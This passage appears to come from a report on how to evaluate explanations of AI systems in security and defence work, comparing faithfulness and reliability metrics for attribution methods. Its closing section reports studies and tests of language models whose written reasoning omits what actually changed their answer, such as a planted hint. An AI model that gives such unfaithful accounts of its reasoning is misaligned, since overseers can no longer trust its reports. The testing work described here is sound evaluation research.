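A pass mark for robustness is therefore meaningful only if the requirement specifies what the attacker knows, how much of the input they can change and how many attempts they get. According to *Unifying VXAI*, evaluators usually limit the change to the input and measure how much the explanation or prediction changes. In security, the evaluator should use the worst result for each alert, because an attacker will choose whichever attempt works best.

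A pass on robustness, unlike a pass on sparsity, needs an expiry date. If the top-ranked feature stays top-ranked under every permitted attack on 950 of 1,000 alerts, that result covers only the attacks in the test, and someone may publish a better attack the following month. Publishing the full test would let outsiders check the result, but it would also show attackers which attacks succeeded.

### What explanations revealed about the detectors

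Warnecke and colleagues also used the explanations to examine what the four systems had learned. They report that features unrelated to security contributed strongly to the predictions of all four, although their detailed discussion names such features for only three. Drebin+ treated a touchscreen, an app-launcher entry and internet permission as signs of a harmless app, even though malware often has them too. VulDeePecker gave weight to semicolons, brackets and equals signs.

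Mimicus+ is the clearest example of a flaw that accuracy figures had hidden. It classified 99.4% of the test files correctly, but the explanations showed that it relied heavily on counts of JavaScript elements, which appear in 88% of the malicious documents and 6% of the harmless ones. Because the dataset has 5,000 documents of each kind, a rule that flagged every document with JavaScript would be right 91% of the time.

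JavaScript is at least a sensible warning sign, since malicious PDFs often use it. But the explanations also highlighted the number of boxes in US letter size, which has nothing to do with security. A buyer who saw only the 99.4% would not know that the detector might fail on malicious documents without JavaScript, or on files that use another paper size.

Explanations can also confirm that a detector has learned something useful. For the GoldDream family of Android malware, LRP pointed analysts examining DAMD to a sequence of instructions in the function that intercepts text messages and calls. The same sequence appeared in every GoldDream sample.

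Researchers still use explanations to look for irrelevant cues. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) does this for malware classifiers by approximating them with small decision trees. It also criticises most attribution tools as unstable.

An unfaithful explanation can mislead this kind of search. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, prove that one version of SHAP can give credit to features that the model never uses. This version, conditional SHAP, fills in missing features to match the known ones. If m features all carry the same information and the model uses only one of them, each receives

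attribution = (model's output − average output) / m

Suppose a detector gives a file a score of 0.9, compared with an average of 0.5, and uses only one measure of how random the file's bytes look. If no other measure in the data contains the same information, the explanation assigns the full difference of 0.4 to that measure. If three others do, it assigns 0.1 to each of the four. An analyst would conclude that the detector relies on four signals, although deleting any of the three unused ones would leave the score unchanged.

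The other main version, interventional SHAP, fills in missing features from unrelated files. Mohseni and colleagues show that this can create combinations of features that no real program would have, so the explanation partly reflects how the detector behaves on impossible files. They accept SHAP as a limited diagnostic if the analyst states which data it uses and checks the result against what is known about malware.

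### Which criteria researchers kept

The scores in the 2019 study are mainly of historical interest because its networks are now old, but its criteria are still in use. Arreche and Abdallah kept all six. In *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026), Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues require fidelity, sparsity, stability and low latency from a network that produces its own explanations. They tested it on five security tasks. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) uses sparsity, stability and efficiency. *PROVEX* (2025) measures the faithfulness of explanations for an intrusion detector by their comprehensiveness (0.82) and sufficiency (0.15, where lower is better).

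Completeness and resistance to manipulation appear less often. This is unfortunate, because they are the two criteria that deal most directly with an adversary.

Later studies have also kept the names of the criteria more consistently than their definitions. Warnecke and colleagues use "stability" to mean consistency across repeated runs on the same input. In the 5G study, it means similarity between explanations of alerts from the same type of attack, so a method could score perfectly by giving one fixed list of features for each attack type, whatever the model did. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026) measures how much an explanation changes after small changes to the input that leave the prediction the same.

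Arreche and Abdallah redefined completeness by changing an input's top two features and counting the explanation as valid if the predicted class changed, which is closer to a test of faithfulness. On one dataset, LRP passed for 96% to 100% of samples, depending on the class. On another, its best result for any class was 33%. If a contract required "completeness" without defining it, a supplier could therefore use either a check for blank explanations or Arreche and Abdallah's test.

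Efficiency is defined more consistently, but Tolay found that it depends heavily on the model. Explaining 5,000 decisions with the same SHAP method took 701 seconds for a random forest and 1.5 seconds for XGBoost, another model built from decision trees. The random forest's explanations were more stable overall. A buyer who needs both speed and stability has to test the detector and the explanation method together.

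### Whether analysts took part

Analysts had a limited role in most of these evaluations. For *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification*, Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025) worked with the security operations centre of Tallinn University of Technology. They trained a neural network on 60 days of real alerts to separate important ones from irrelevant ones. When asked which features mattered, the centre's analysts named five, including how often a detection rule fires each day.

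The researchers then measured how many of those five features each method placed at the top of its explanations. DeepLIFT scored highest, with 68% on average, and Integrated Gradients lowest, with 34%. The researchers call this score "reliability", but it measures plausibility, so a faithful explanation could score poorly. The study did not compare how analysts handled alerts with and without explanations, so it cannot show whether the explanations helped them.

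A second measure in the study looks unusable as a pass mark. It is meant to give the share of total relevance that falls on the analysts' five features, but DeepLIFT's average of 0.78 has a standard deviation of 25. Positive and negative relevance values can cancel out, and dividing by a total close to zero makes the share enormous.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) uses a task closer to the analyst's job. It recorded the accuracy, speed, workload and trust of 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students as they sorted simulated alerts with four styles of explanation.

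### Whether the ranking held

The ranking of methods did not hold. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) ran a faithfulness test on four intrusion datasets, using explanation methods both in their standard form and adapted to respect the rules of network traffic. For example, the adapted methods do not give a connection any flags that exist only in a different protocol. The table compares their results for neural networks with those of the earlier studies.

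| Study | Test of faithfulness | Methods, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Warnecke and colleagues | Remove the top features; lower is better | Integrated Gradients 0.43, LRP 0.45, LIME 0.58, gradients 0.60, LEMNA 0.70, SHAP 0.82 |
| Arreche and Abdallah | Retrain the model without the top features | LRP, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (no overall score) |
| Kalakoti and colleagues | Replace random sets of features; higher is better | DeepLIFT 0.76, LIME 0.42, SHAP 0.40, Integrated Gradients 0.18 |
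| El-Mahmoud and colleagues, standard methods | Replace top features with averages; higher is better | SHAP 0.63, Integrated Gradients 0.57, DeepLIFT 0.51, LIME 0.28 |
| El-Mahmoud and colleagues, adapted methods | Same | SHAP 0.62, DeepLIFT 0.54, Integrated Gradients 0.43, LIME −0.07 |

Integrated Gradients ranked first in 2019 but last on the Tallinn alerts, where DeepLIFT ranked first. Warnecke and colleagues had left out DeepLIFT because they considered it closely related to Integrated Gradients. SHAP ranked last in 2019 but first in the 2026 study.

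The studies used different data and models, so these reversals have several possible causes. One may be the replacement value. Warnecke and colleagues mostly replaced features with zeros, while El-Mahmoud and colleagues used averages, which suits SHAP because it measures influence relative to the average output.

Even the advantage in stability depends on the settings. In six of El-Mahmoud and colleagues' twelve comparisons, standard LIME gave the same top features on every run, which it never did in 2019. When they adapted LIME to the traffic rules, the average overlap in those six cases fell to 0.575. They also changed LIME's sampling, so the rules alone may not explain the fall.

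A standard that named Integrated Gradients as the approved method in 2020 would have required suppliers to use the method that was least faithful of the four on the Tallinn alerts. It would be safer for a standard to specify the test and require each supplier to pass it on the buyer's own model and data.

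## Why explanation methods are hard to compare

Evaluators have no correct explanation of a neural network to check other explanations against, so they rely on metrics. For the same reason, they cannot directly check whether a faithfulness metric gives its best scores to the most faithful explanations, as it is supposed to.

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "Challenge of Unverifiability". Photographs on which experts have marked the relevant object do not solve the problem, because the network may have relied on something else. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) describes an attempt to create correct explanations to check against by generating images from known rules. This worked only for very simple models, and the results poorly predicted what happened with more complex ones.

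Researchers can check explanations against an approximate answer key. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) join four photographs into a mosaic, for example two of tabby cats and two of sports cars. An explanation of the output "tabby" should give its positive importance to the cats. If it gives 6 units to the cats and 2 to the cars, its precision is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75.

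This score works if the network finds its evidence for cats in pictures of cats. But an army's network might have learned to recognise tanks by the mud around them. If one of the truck pictures in the mosaic is muddy, a faithful explanation of "tank" would highlight the mud beside the truck and score lower as a result. The score is therefore least trustworthy for flawed models, which buyers most want to detect.

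Researchers can still test whether a metric is reliable, meaning that it gives consistent rankings. Bathroom scales that show 70 kilograms and then 76 a minute later are faulty, whatever the person weighs. The test doesn't catch every fault, since scales that always add five kilograms would pass.

### Reliability tests borrowed from psychology

Psychologists can't observe a trait such as anxiety directly, so they check whether different raters and different tests agree. Tomsett and colleagues applied the same checks to metrics for saliency maps, which are heat maps that give every pixel a relevance value.

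Researchers trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks, and it classified 86% of the test images correctly. Four explanation methods, one of them a version of SHAP, produced saliency maps for all 10,000 test images. A fifth set of maps came from an edge detector, which traces outlines without using the network. Its maps look like plausible explanations, but they can be faithful to the network only by accident.

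One of the metrics was a deletion test called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) × the sum of f(x) − f(xₖ) for k = 1 to L

Here f(x) is the network's score for the class it predicted, xₖ is the image after k pixels have been removed, and L is at most 100. The result is averaged over all images. A high AOPC is good when the most relevant pixels are removed first, because the score should fall quickly, and a low AOPC is good when the least relevant pixels are removed first. The other metric, called "faithfulness", changes one pixel at a time and measures how well the relevance values correlate with the changes in the score. Because a pixel can't actually be deleted, Tomsett and colleagues replaced it with either the average colour of the dataset or a random colour.

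| Kind of reliability | Question | Coefficient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-rater | Does the metric rank the methods in the same order for every image? | Krippendorff's α | 0.04 to 0.48 |
| Inter-method | Do the scores of different methods rise and fall together from image to image? | Average Spearman correlation | 0.13 to 0.67 |
| Internal consistency | Do metrics of the same quality agree about the same explanations? | Spearman correlation | 0.00 to 0.34 between "faithfulness" and AOPC with the most relevant pixels first |

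Krippendorff's α is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the disagreement between the rankings and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings look random. Researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. The best result was 0.48, well below this threshold, even though the edge detector's predictable position made the rankings more alike. Without the edge detector, the best α was 0.37.

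The ranking of the methods reversed when pixels were deleted in the opposite order. When the most relevant pixels were deleted first, SHAP or a simpler gradient method scored best, depending on the replacement colour. When the least relevant pixels were deleted first, the edge detector scored best, beating SHAP on a test of faithfulness even though it uses no information about the network. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that this is because edge detectors give low relevance to large areas of plain colour, and painting over those areas removes little that the network could have used. A supplier could therefore pass such a test with saliency maps that resemble outline drawings and explain nothing about the network.

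For SHAP, the AOPC scores from the two orders of deletion had a correlation of 0.77. This positive correlation means that the two tests tended to disagree, because on the definitions above, a high score is good in one test and bad in the other. The images on which SHAP did best in the first test tended to be the ones on which it did worst in the second, probably because the network was very sensitive to any change to those images.

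The low values of α may reflect real differences between images rather than faults in the metric. SHAP may be the better method for frogs and another method for trucks, in which case even a perfect metric would rank them differently from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the faults of the metric from those of the model and the explanation method. They tested one network on one dataset, and claim only that such metrics can be unreliable. Either way, an analyst faces the same difficulty, because an average over 10,000 images can be precise, as theirs were, without showing which method to trust for a single alert.

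The US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence paid for this study, and one of its five authors listed the Army laboratory and the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton as affiliations. Defence-funded research had therefore produced evidence against the available metrics several years before JSP 936, which sets no measure for explanations. The paper carries the usual disclaimer that its conclusions are not official policy.

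### Disturbing a metric on purpose

Hedström and colleagues built MetaQuantus, a software tool that tests the reliability of metrics by looking for two kinds of failure. A metric can react too much to a minor disturbance, which leaves the model's prediction unchanged, or too little to a disruptive one, which changes the prediction. The tool disturbs either the input, by adding noise, or the model, by multiplying its weights by random numbers that are close to 1 for a minor disturbance and far from 1 for a disruptive one.

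An evaluator might add a few bytes to a connection's traffic and check that the intrusion detector still raises the alarm. A faithfulness metric that ranked SHAP above LIME before the change should still do so. She would then randomly change the detector's weights until it classified the connection differently. The explanations should now account for the original alarm much less well, and their faithfulness scores should drop.

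MetaQuantus averages four marks, two for each kind of disturbance, to give a score between 0 and 1. Hedström and colleagues tested ten metrics on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with three explanation methods. The table shows six of the ten. The last two columns are averages of the input test and the model test.

| Metric | Quality it is meant to measure | Overall score | Same rank after a minor disturbance | Worse score after a disruptive one |
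|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Flipping | Faithfulness | 0.70 | 71% | 72% |
| Faithfulness Correlation | Faithfulness | 0.48 | 34% | 51% |
| Sparseness | Sparsity | 0.64 | 87% | 53% |
| Complexity | Sparsity | 0.56 | 100% | 17% |
| Max-Sensitivity | Stability between similar inputs | 0.61 | 93% | 23% |
| Pointing-Game | Overlap with the object in the picture | 0.54 | 92% | 11% |

Faithfulness Correlation gave an explanation method the same rank 34% of the time after a disturbance too small to change the prediction. Random ranking of three methods would give the same rank 33% of the time. The three methods may have been close in quality, which would make their order easy to change, but Pixel-Flipping ranked the same methods far more consistently.

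The Pointing-Game has the opposite weakness. It checks whether the pixel with the highest relevance lies inside an outline of the object, so almost any pixel passes if the object fills most of the picture. Its score got worse in only 11% of cases after a disruptive change.

One of the four marks is stricter than it looks. It is the average p-value from a statistical test that compares a metric's scores before and after a minor disturbance, and its ideal value is 1. If the disturbance only changes the scores at random, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5, which is roughly what most of the ten metrics got. An acceptable metric might therefore reach only about 0.875 overall, even with full marks on the other three parts, so the 0.70 for Pixel-Flipping is better than it appears.

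Hedström and colleagues warn that a reliable metric is not necessarily valid. They have tried their tool for testing metrics only on image classification, so a security agency would have to repeat the work on network traffic. However, the tests don't require known correct explanations or human evaluators, and a buyer could run them on its own model before writing a metric into a contract.

### Twenty metrics and seventeen methods

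Most comparisons of explanation methods are small. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) reviews 18 earlier studies of image models, which tested different methods with different metrics. Grad-CAM, a popular method that highlights broad regions of an image, did well in some of these studies and poorly in others.

Their own benchmark, LATEC, covers 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics: 11 for faithfulness, 6 for stability (which they call robustness) and 3 for complexity, which is close to sparsity. They used photographs, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds (sets of points in space, like those a laser scanner records). Using three datasets and three types of model for each kind of data, they tested 7,560 combinations and produced about 378,000 scores.

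The faithfulness metrics often disagreed. LRP Attention, a method for image models, ranked first of the 17 methods on three metrics, sixteenth on two others and last on sufficiency (not the version that DeYoung and colleagues defined). Its average rank of 7.5 suggests a slightly better than average method, but hardly any of its individual ranks were close to that.

Klein and colleagues also tested whether the metrics agreed more than random rankings would. The metrics did so in only about 27% of cases for four of the methods, including occlusion (covering part of the image and observing the output), but in a large majority of cases for three methods related to SHAP. So the choice of metric can decide the result for some methods and matters much less for others.

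The three complexity metrics agreed almost perfectly, but Klein and colleagues trust them least. These metrics rated Grad-CAM and the attention methods as complex, although their maps look tidier to a person than most. The metrics treat each pixel separately, so a scatter of isolated dots can count as simpler than one solid patch. Agreement between metrics is weak evidence that they are right if they all share an assumption.

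In the benchmark, rankings of explanation methods mostly carried over between datasets and between types of model, as long as the kind of data stayed the same, which is encouraging for buyers. Rankings in the security studies were less consistent. Expected Gradients, a relative of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, was consistently near the top for faithfulness and stability, but none of the 18 earlier studies had tested it.

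The rankings of explanation methods did not carry over from one kind of data to another. LIME's average rank for faithfulness was 14.7 out of 17 on photographs but 5.2 out of 14 on point clouds, where no method had a better average. A supplier who had shown that a method worked on a drone's camera images would have to test it again on data from the drone's laser scanner.

Because metrics disagree, Klein and colleagues propose using many of them and reporting each method's average rank and the spread of its ranks. The spread is more useful because it shows a buyer when the average is unreliable. The average counts each metric equally, so an idea of explanation quality gains weight whenever researchers invent another metric based on it. Ranks also do not show whether the top method is good enough. Klein and colleagues limited themselves to comparing methods because people cannot interpret the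 raw scores.

### Plenty of metrics, few pass marks

*Unifying VXAI* reviewed 1,459 papers and found 362 that introduced a metric or a variant of one, more than 400 metrics in all. Many differed only in their settings or in details of the dataset, so the review sorted them into 41 groups of metrics that work in similar ways. It left out four more as flawed or unrelated to any quality worth measuring.

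Published metrics are unevenly distributed. Of the 41 groups, 18 mainly measure faithfulness, 12 measure plausibility, and only two measure whether a method can explain every input, a property Warnecke and colleagues named completeness. The largest group, with 119 papers, compares explanations with an answer key in specially prepared data. The second largest, with 75 papers, consists of deletion tests that follow an explanation's ranking. Eight groups have only one paper each. A vote among published metrics would therefore count some approaches far more often than others.

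According to the review, few of the metrics have clear thresholds or benchmarks for what counts as a "good" explanation. Anyone drafting a standard can therefore take a measure, and often a test procedure, from the literature, but will have to set the threshold themselves.

The review also sorts the groups by how much access the evaluator needs, which helps with one practical decision. Thirteen groups need only the explanation and the input, and another 13 need only the outputs or internal activity of the unmodified model. Seven require changes to the input, six require changes to the model, and two work only with specially prepared data or models. The reviewers point out that tests on altered models or artificial data can compare explanation methods in general, but do not show how good the explanations are in the buyer's own system.

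### Disagreement without any noise

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that much of the disagreement between metrics would remain even if measurement were perfect.

Their argument uses three measures. Comprehensiveness, as before, is the fall in the model's score after deletion of the features an explanation names (higher is better). Sufficiency is the fall after deletion of everything else:

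sufficiency = s(x) − s(only r)

where s is the model's score for the output it gave, x is the input and r is the set of named features. A low value is good, since it means that the named features support the output almost by themselves. Infidelity applies to feature attributions rather than to sets of features. The attributions predict how far the score should fall after a disturbance, and the metric compares this with what happens:

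infidelity = the average over all disturbances of (predicted fall − actual fall)²

A low value is good here too.

Suppose a more complicated version of the toy detector scores a connection that has three suspicious features: repeated failed logins (A), an unusual port (B) and night-time traffic (C). In this version, the effect of one feature can depend on another, whereas the original simply added their contributions. Night-time traffic means little on its own, but use of an unusual port at night is a strong sign of an intrusion. The scores are invented.

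| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1.0 |
| B and C | 0.9 |
| A and B | 0.6 |
| A | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 |

One explanation attributes the alarm to the failed logins (A), and another attributes it to the hour (C). The failed logins rank higher on sufficiency, which favours the feature that, when kept alone, lowers the score least. Keeping only A lowers the score by 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, while keeping only C lowers it by 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. The hour ranks higher on comprehensiveness, which favours the feature whose deletion lowers the score most. Deleting A lowers the score by 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1, while deleting C lowers it by 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4.

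This example involves no uncertainty, because the scores are exact, nothing is sampled, and anyone can see what the detector does. Each explanation correctly describes one of two facts: failed logins are the more suspicious feature on their own, but this alarm's score would have been almost as high without them.

Infidelity instead measures the squared error between the change in score that an attribution predicts and the actual change when the input is disturbed. If the disturbances delete one feature at a time, an attribution of 0.5 for the failed logins predicts that deleting them will lower the score by 0.5. The score actually falls by 0.1, so the squared error is 0.16. The best attribution for the failed logins on this test is 0.1, even though failed logins alone can produce half the maximum score.

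Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics "rank-non-equivalent" if they can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. To prove this for all three pairs of metrics, they built a model with four features and a maximum score of 20, and compared three explanations of one output. The two metrics for sets of features use the top two features in each explanation.

| Explanation | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
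|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Second | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| Third | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one test. The first exactly predicts the effect of deleting any single feature but comes last on the other two tests. The model is fairly ordinary, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

### The choices inside a faithfulness metric

Shanklin and colleagues break a faithfulness metric down into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour (the assessment rule), and how to combine the results into one number. They rewrote eight published metrics in this form, and each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. The table gives four of the rewritten metrics.

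| Metric | Comparison | What counts in the explanation's favour | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Input with only the named features | The score stays high | One comparison |
| Comprehensiveness | Input without the named features | The score falls | One comparison |
| Infidelity | Inputs after a chosen set of disturbances | The attributions predict each change in the score | Average |
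| Faithfulness Correlation | Inputs with random groups of features replaced | Higher total attributions go with larger falls | Correlation |

Shanklin and colleagues think the choices differ mainly because a list of features does not make a definite claim, and an explanation can be accurate only if it makes one. The list may mean "the alarm depended on these" or "these were enough for the alarm". Calling the list "faithful" means that its claim is true, but does not specify which claim. They think it matters less that researchers might mean different things by "faithfulness", or might be measuring the same quantity with more or less error.

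This is persuasive for the metrics they consider, though their framework makes the conclusion easier to reach. It includes only metrics that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs, so all eight necessarily share a standard of accuracy. It excludes tests that retrain the model, like the one Arreche and Abdallah used. Anyone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the network's internal computation is using a different definition of faithfulness, which no choice of inputs would satisfy. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that other definitions are possible.

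Some of the earlier results look different under their account. Deleting the most relevant pixels first tests whether the output depended on them, while deleting the least relevant first tests whether the remaining pixels were enough to produce it. Tomsett and colleagues took the opposite rankings from these two tests as a sign of poor internal consistency, but two good metrics of different claims could also produce them. It is still a flaw if a metric reorders the methods after slight noise is added. The colour used to replace deleted pixels is a harder case, and Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether such a setting belongs to the claim or to the measurement.

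### What a credit refusal can settle

Shanklin and colleagues think the setting should justify any choices that the word "faithful" cannot determine. The setting consists of the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose. They test this idea on the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which have to state the "principal reasons" for the decision.

Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a method for selecting these reasons, and the bank later applied for a patent. The method compares the applicant with a reference profile that the lender would approve. It uses a version of the Shapley value to divide the difference in score among factors such as credit history, and the notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

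A refusal notice explains why the lender refused this applicant and should help her see where she fell short. These are good reasons to choose a reference profile that only just qualifies. The official commentary on the regulation also lists comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score as one acceptable method. The bank's procedure allows this, but its worked example used a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every measure.

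The setting does not determine how to treat factors that act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk, but neither adds any alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley calculation splits the 4 points equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the recent applications. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points. If the lender's record of the applicant's credit use is wrong, the notice gives her no reason to check it.

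Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone does not solve the problem. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes none of it to either factor. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open, and anyone who uses the Shapley ranking has to justify it.

### One metric for everything, or one for each use

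The evidence is against a universal metric, at least for faithfulness, though many supporters of standardisation hope for one. More data would not break the tie between the failed logins and the hour, and averaging sufficiency with comprehensiveness would produce a number that measures neither. Choosing the most reliable metric would not solve the problem either. Pixel-Flipping did well in MetaQuantus, but it tests whether an output depended on the top-ranked features, which is the wrong test for a user who needs to know whether those features were enough to produce the output.

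Supporters make the good point that a standard doesn't have to be universal and could fix the choices separately for each use. Once the comparisons, the assessment rule and the method of combination are written down, two evaluators who test the same explanations should get nearly the same result. Shanklin and colleagues agree that judgements of faithfulness are then determinate. They recommend publishing the choices and the reasons for them, so that others can challenge both.

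Analysts in a security operations centre could use an explanation in different ways. One who wants to clear an alarm checks the stated reasons, finds that the failed logins came from an employee who forgot a password, and closes the case. Closing it is safe only if the alarm depended on the failed logins, so the standard should require comprehensiveness. In the example, an explanation that named only the failed logins would do badly on that test, because the connection still scores 0.9 without them. A colleague may instead use the explanation to write a filter that blocks similar traffic. The filter will use only the features the explanation names, so those features must be enough on their own, and the standard should require sufficiency.

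The replacement value also depends on the use. If the analyst wants to know why a connection stood out from the centre's normal traffic, the evaluator should replace features with typical values from that network. Where an attacker might influence which case arises, a standard could require evaluators to report the worst result across the altered inputs instead of the average.

This approach takes more work than using a single metric. Somebody has to describe each use in enough detail to justify the choices, and a supplier who sells to several kinds of user has to pass several tests. A good result for clearing alarms would not be evidence that the same explanations are safe for writing filters, and buyers would have to avoid treating it as such. Although American credit law has required lenders to give reasons since the 1970s and has an official commentary with examples, it still leaves part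 of the choice open. Defence rules that require "appropriate" understanding give a drafter much less guidance.

Settling the choices also doesn't help if the metric fails its reliability tests. A committee could choose the right claim to test and still get a ranking of suppliers that a little noise would overturn. The buyer would have to run checks like those of Tomsett and Hedström on its own model and data before setting a pass mark. When the explanation is a paragraph of text, the comparison is hard even to define, because there is no ready list of features to delete.

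## Measuring the explanations that language models write

When asked why it gave an answer, a language model will write a paragraph of reasons. It generates this paragraph in the same way as any other text, so the reasons can be fluent and relevant without describing what produced the answer. LIME and SHAP also make mistakes, but they calculate their explanations from the model's response to altered inputs, while a written explanation need not be based on any such measurement.

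Armed forces already use language models on a large scale. On 31 August 2026 the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, which had offered staff a version of Google's Gemini since December 2025. A department release quoted in The Ritz Herald's *War Department Adds ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil Platform* (2026) lists planning, policy, logistics and administration as uses for the new ChatGPT Mil. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* reports that over 1.7 million of the department's more than 3 million personnel have used the platform.

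Tucker reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) that ChatGPT Mil was approved for unclassified work after months of security testing. Security testing checks how well a system protects information, so a system could pass and still give false reasons for its answers. The American rules described earlier, the "traceable" principle and Directive 3000.09, contain no method for testing explanations.

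### Reasons written before and after the answer

An explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it. Reasoning models also write out their steps before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. This text can influence the answer, because the model takes its own earlier words as input when it generates the next ones. It may therefore be better evidence of how the model reached the answer, but a model may also settle on an answer early and keep writing. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research that found this "performative" reasoning, and other work suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task.

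Suppose an intelligence cell gives a language model twelve reports about a garrison and asks which unit will leave first. The model answers the engineer battalion, and explains that its fuel deliveries have tripled and it has cancelled leave. An evaluator then adds "The previous shift thought it was the artillery regiment" to the request. The model changes its answer to the artillery regiment and explains that the regiment has been servicing its vehicles.

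The reports mention the servicing, so an officer who checked the explanation against them would find nothing wrong. But the model had the same reports the first time, and its answer changed only when the evaluator added the line.

### Changing the input

The most common faithfulness test for written reasoning adds a hint to the question. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, describes one version. The evaluator first asks questions without a hint and keeps those that the model answers correctly. She then adds a hint that suggests a wrong answer and counts how often the model switches to that answer. A second language model judges whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint's influence.

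faithfulness score = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

Starting from correct answers makes it easier to attribute a switch to the hint, since a model that was already wrong might have changed its answer anyway. *CRoS* also uses open-ended questions, because a model choosing from a short list can pick the hinted answer by chance.

If the intelligence cell's model answers 150 test questions correctly, switches to the hinted answer on 40 of them and acknowledges the hint in 14, it scores 14 ÷ 40 = 35%. A second model that switches on four questions and acknowledges the hint once scores 25%. The second model scores lower even though it changed only three of its 150 answers without acknowledging the hint, compared with 26 for the first. A buyer would therefore need to know both the score and how often the hint changed the answer.

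A planted hint tests only one influence, which the evaluator chose in advance. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses a broader test. It measures how much the answer changes when the evaluator changes each concept in a question, and how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered. An explanation method counts as faithful if the two measurements match. In the garrison reports, an evaluator could vary the fuel deliveries, the cancelled leave and the nationality of the source. If nationality often changed the answer but the explanations never cited it, the model would score badly.

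Researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning in response to ordinary questions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a check that needs no answer key. The evaluator asks a model whether X is greater than Y, and then whether Y is greater than X. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong at least once, even if its reasoning looks sensible both times. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that reasoning models generally do better than other models on natural questions but still produce unfaithful reasoning.

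### Altering the reasoning

The other kind of test keeps the question the same and changes the chain of thought. The evaluator lets the model write its reasoning, stops it before it answers, alters part of the reasoning and has the model continue from there. If the answer changes, it depended on the altered part.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes two purposes of such tests. Cutting the reasoning short or removing a step shows whether the model needs the text. Inserting an error shows whether the text constrains what the model writes next. In the garrison example, the evaluator could first delete everything after the sentence about fuel and ask for an answer. If the model still chooses the engineers, it did not need the later steps. She could then restore the text, change the fuel sentence to say that the deliveries went to the artillery, and see whether the answer changes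 to match.

An answer that changes is easier to interpret than one that stays the same. A model that still chooses the engineers after the change may have ignored its written reasoning, or it may have compared the altered sentence with the original reports and corrected the error, which is what an intelligence officer would want. The evaluator could look for a correction in the text that follows, but its absence would not prove that the model had ignored the sentence.

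A model can also pass this test and fail the hint test. If the note from the previous shift leads it to write three sentences about the artillery, and its answer depends on those sentences, altering them will change the answer. The model therefore passes this test, but it fails the hint test because its reasoning omits the note. An officer who wants to know whether the system simply repeats colleagues' opinions needs the hint test. An officer who plans to correct a step in the reasoning and let the model continue needs the test that alters the reasoning, because it shows whether the answer will follow the correction.

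### Two metrics that disagreed on half the explanations

When a model writes its explanation after its answer, altering the explanation cannot change that answer. Evaluators therefore give the altered explanation back to the model in a new session. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues compared two metrics that use this technique in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (August 2026). They mainly wanted to know whether explanations improve a model's answers when they appear as examples in a prompt, and they used the metrics to choose the examples.

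The first metric is the average of three scores:

- The model writes at least five questions that its explanation can answer, then judges whether the explanation answers each one. The score is the share it can answer.
- The model rewrites the explanation to support a different answer. The score is 1 if its own answer changes when it reads the new version, and 0 otherwise.
- The model names the five words that mattered most, and the evaluator removes them. If the model does not then report that it has too little information, the score is 0. If it does, the evaluator removes the words one at a time, and the score is the share of removals after which the model again reports too little information.

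Dhaini and colleagues counted an explanation as faithful if this average reached the 75th percentile for that model and dataset.

In the second, simpler metric, the model edits its explanation as little as possible to make it support a chosen alternative answer, then answers the question again with the edited explanation as context. The original explanation counts as faithful if the model's new answer is that alternative.

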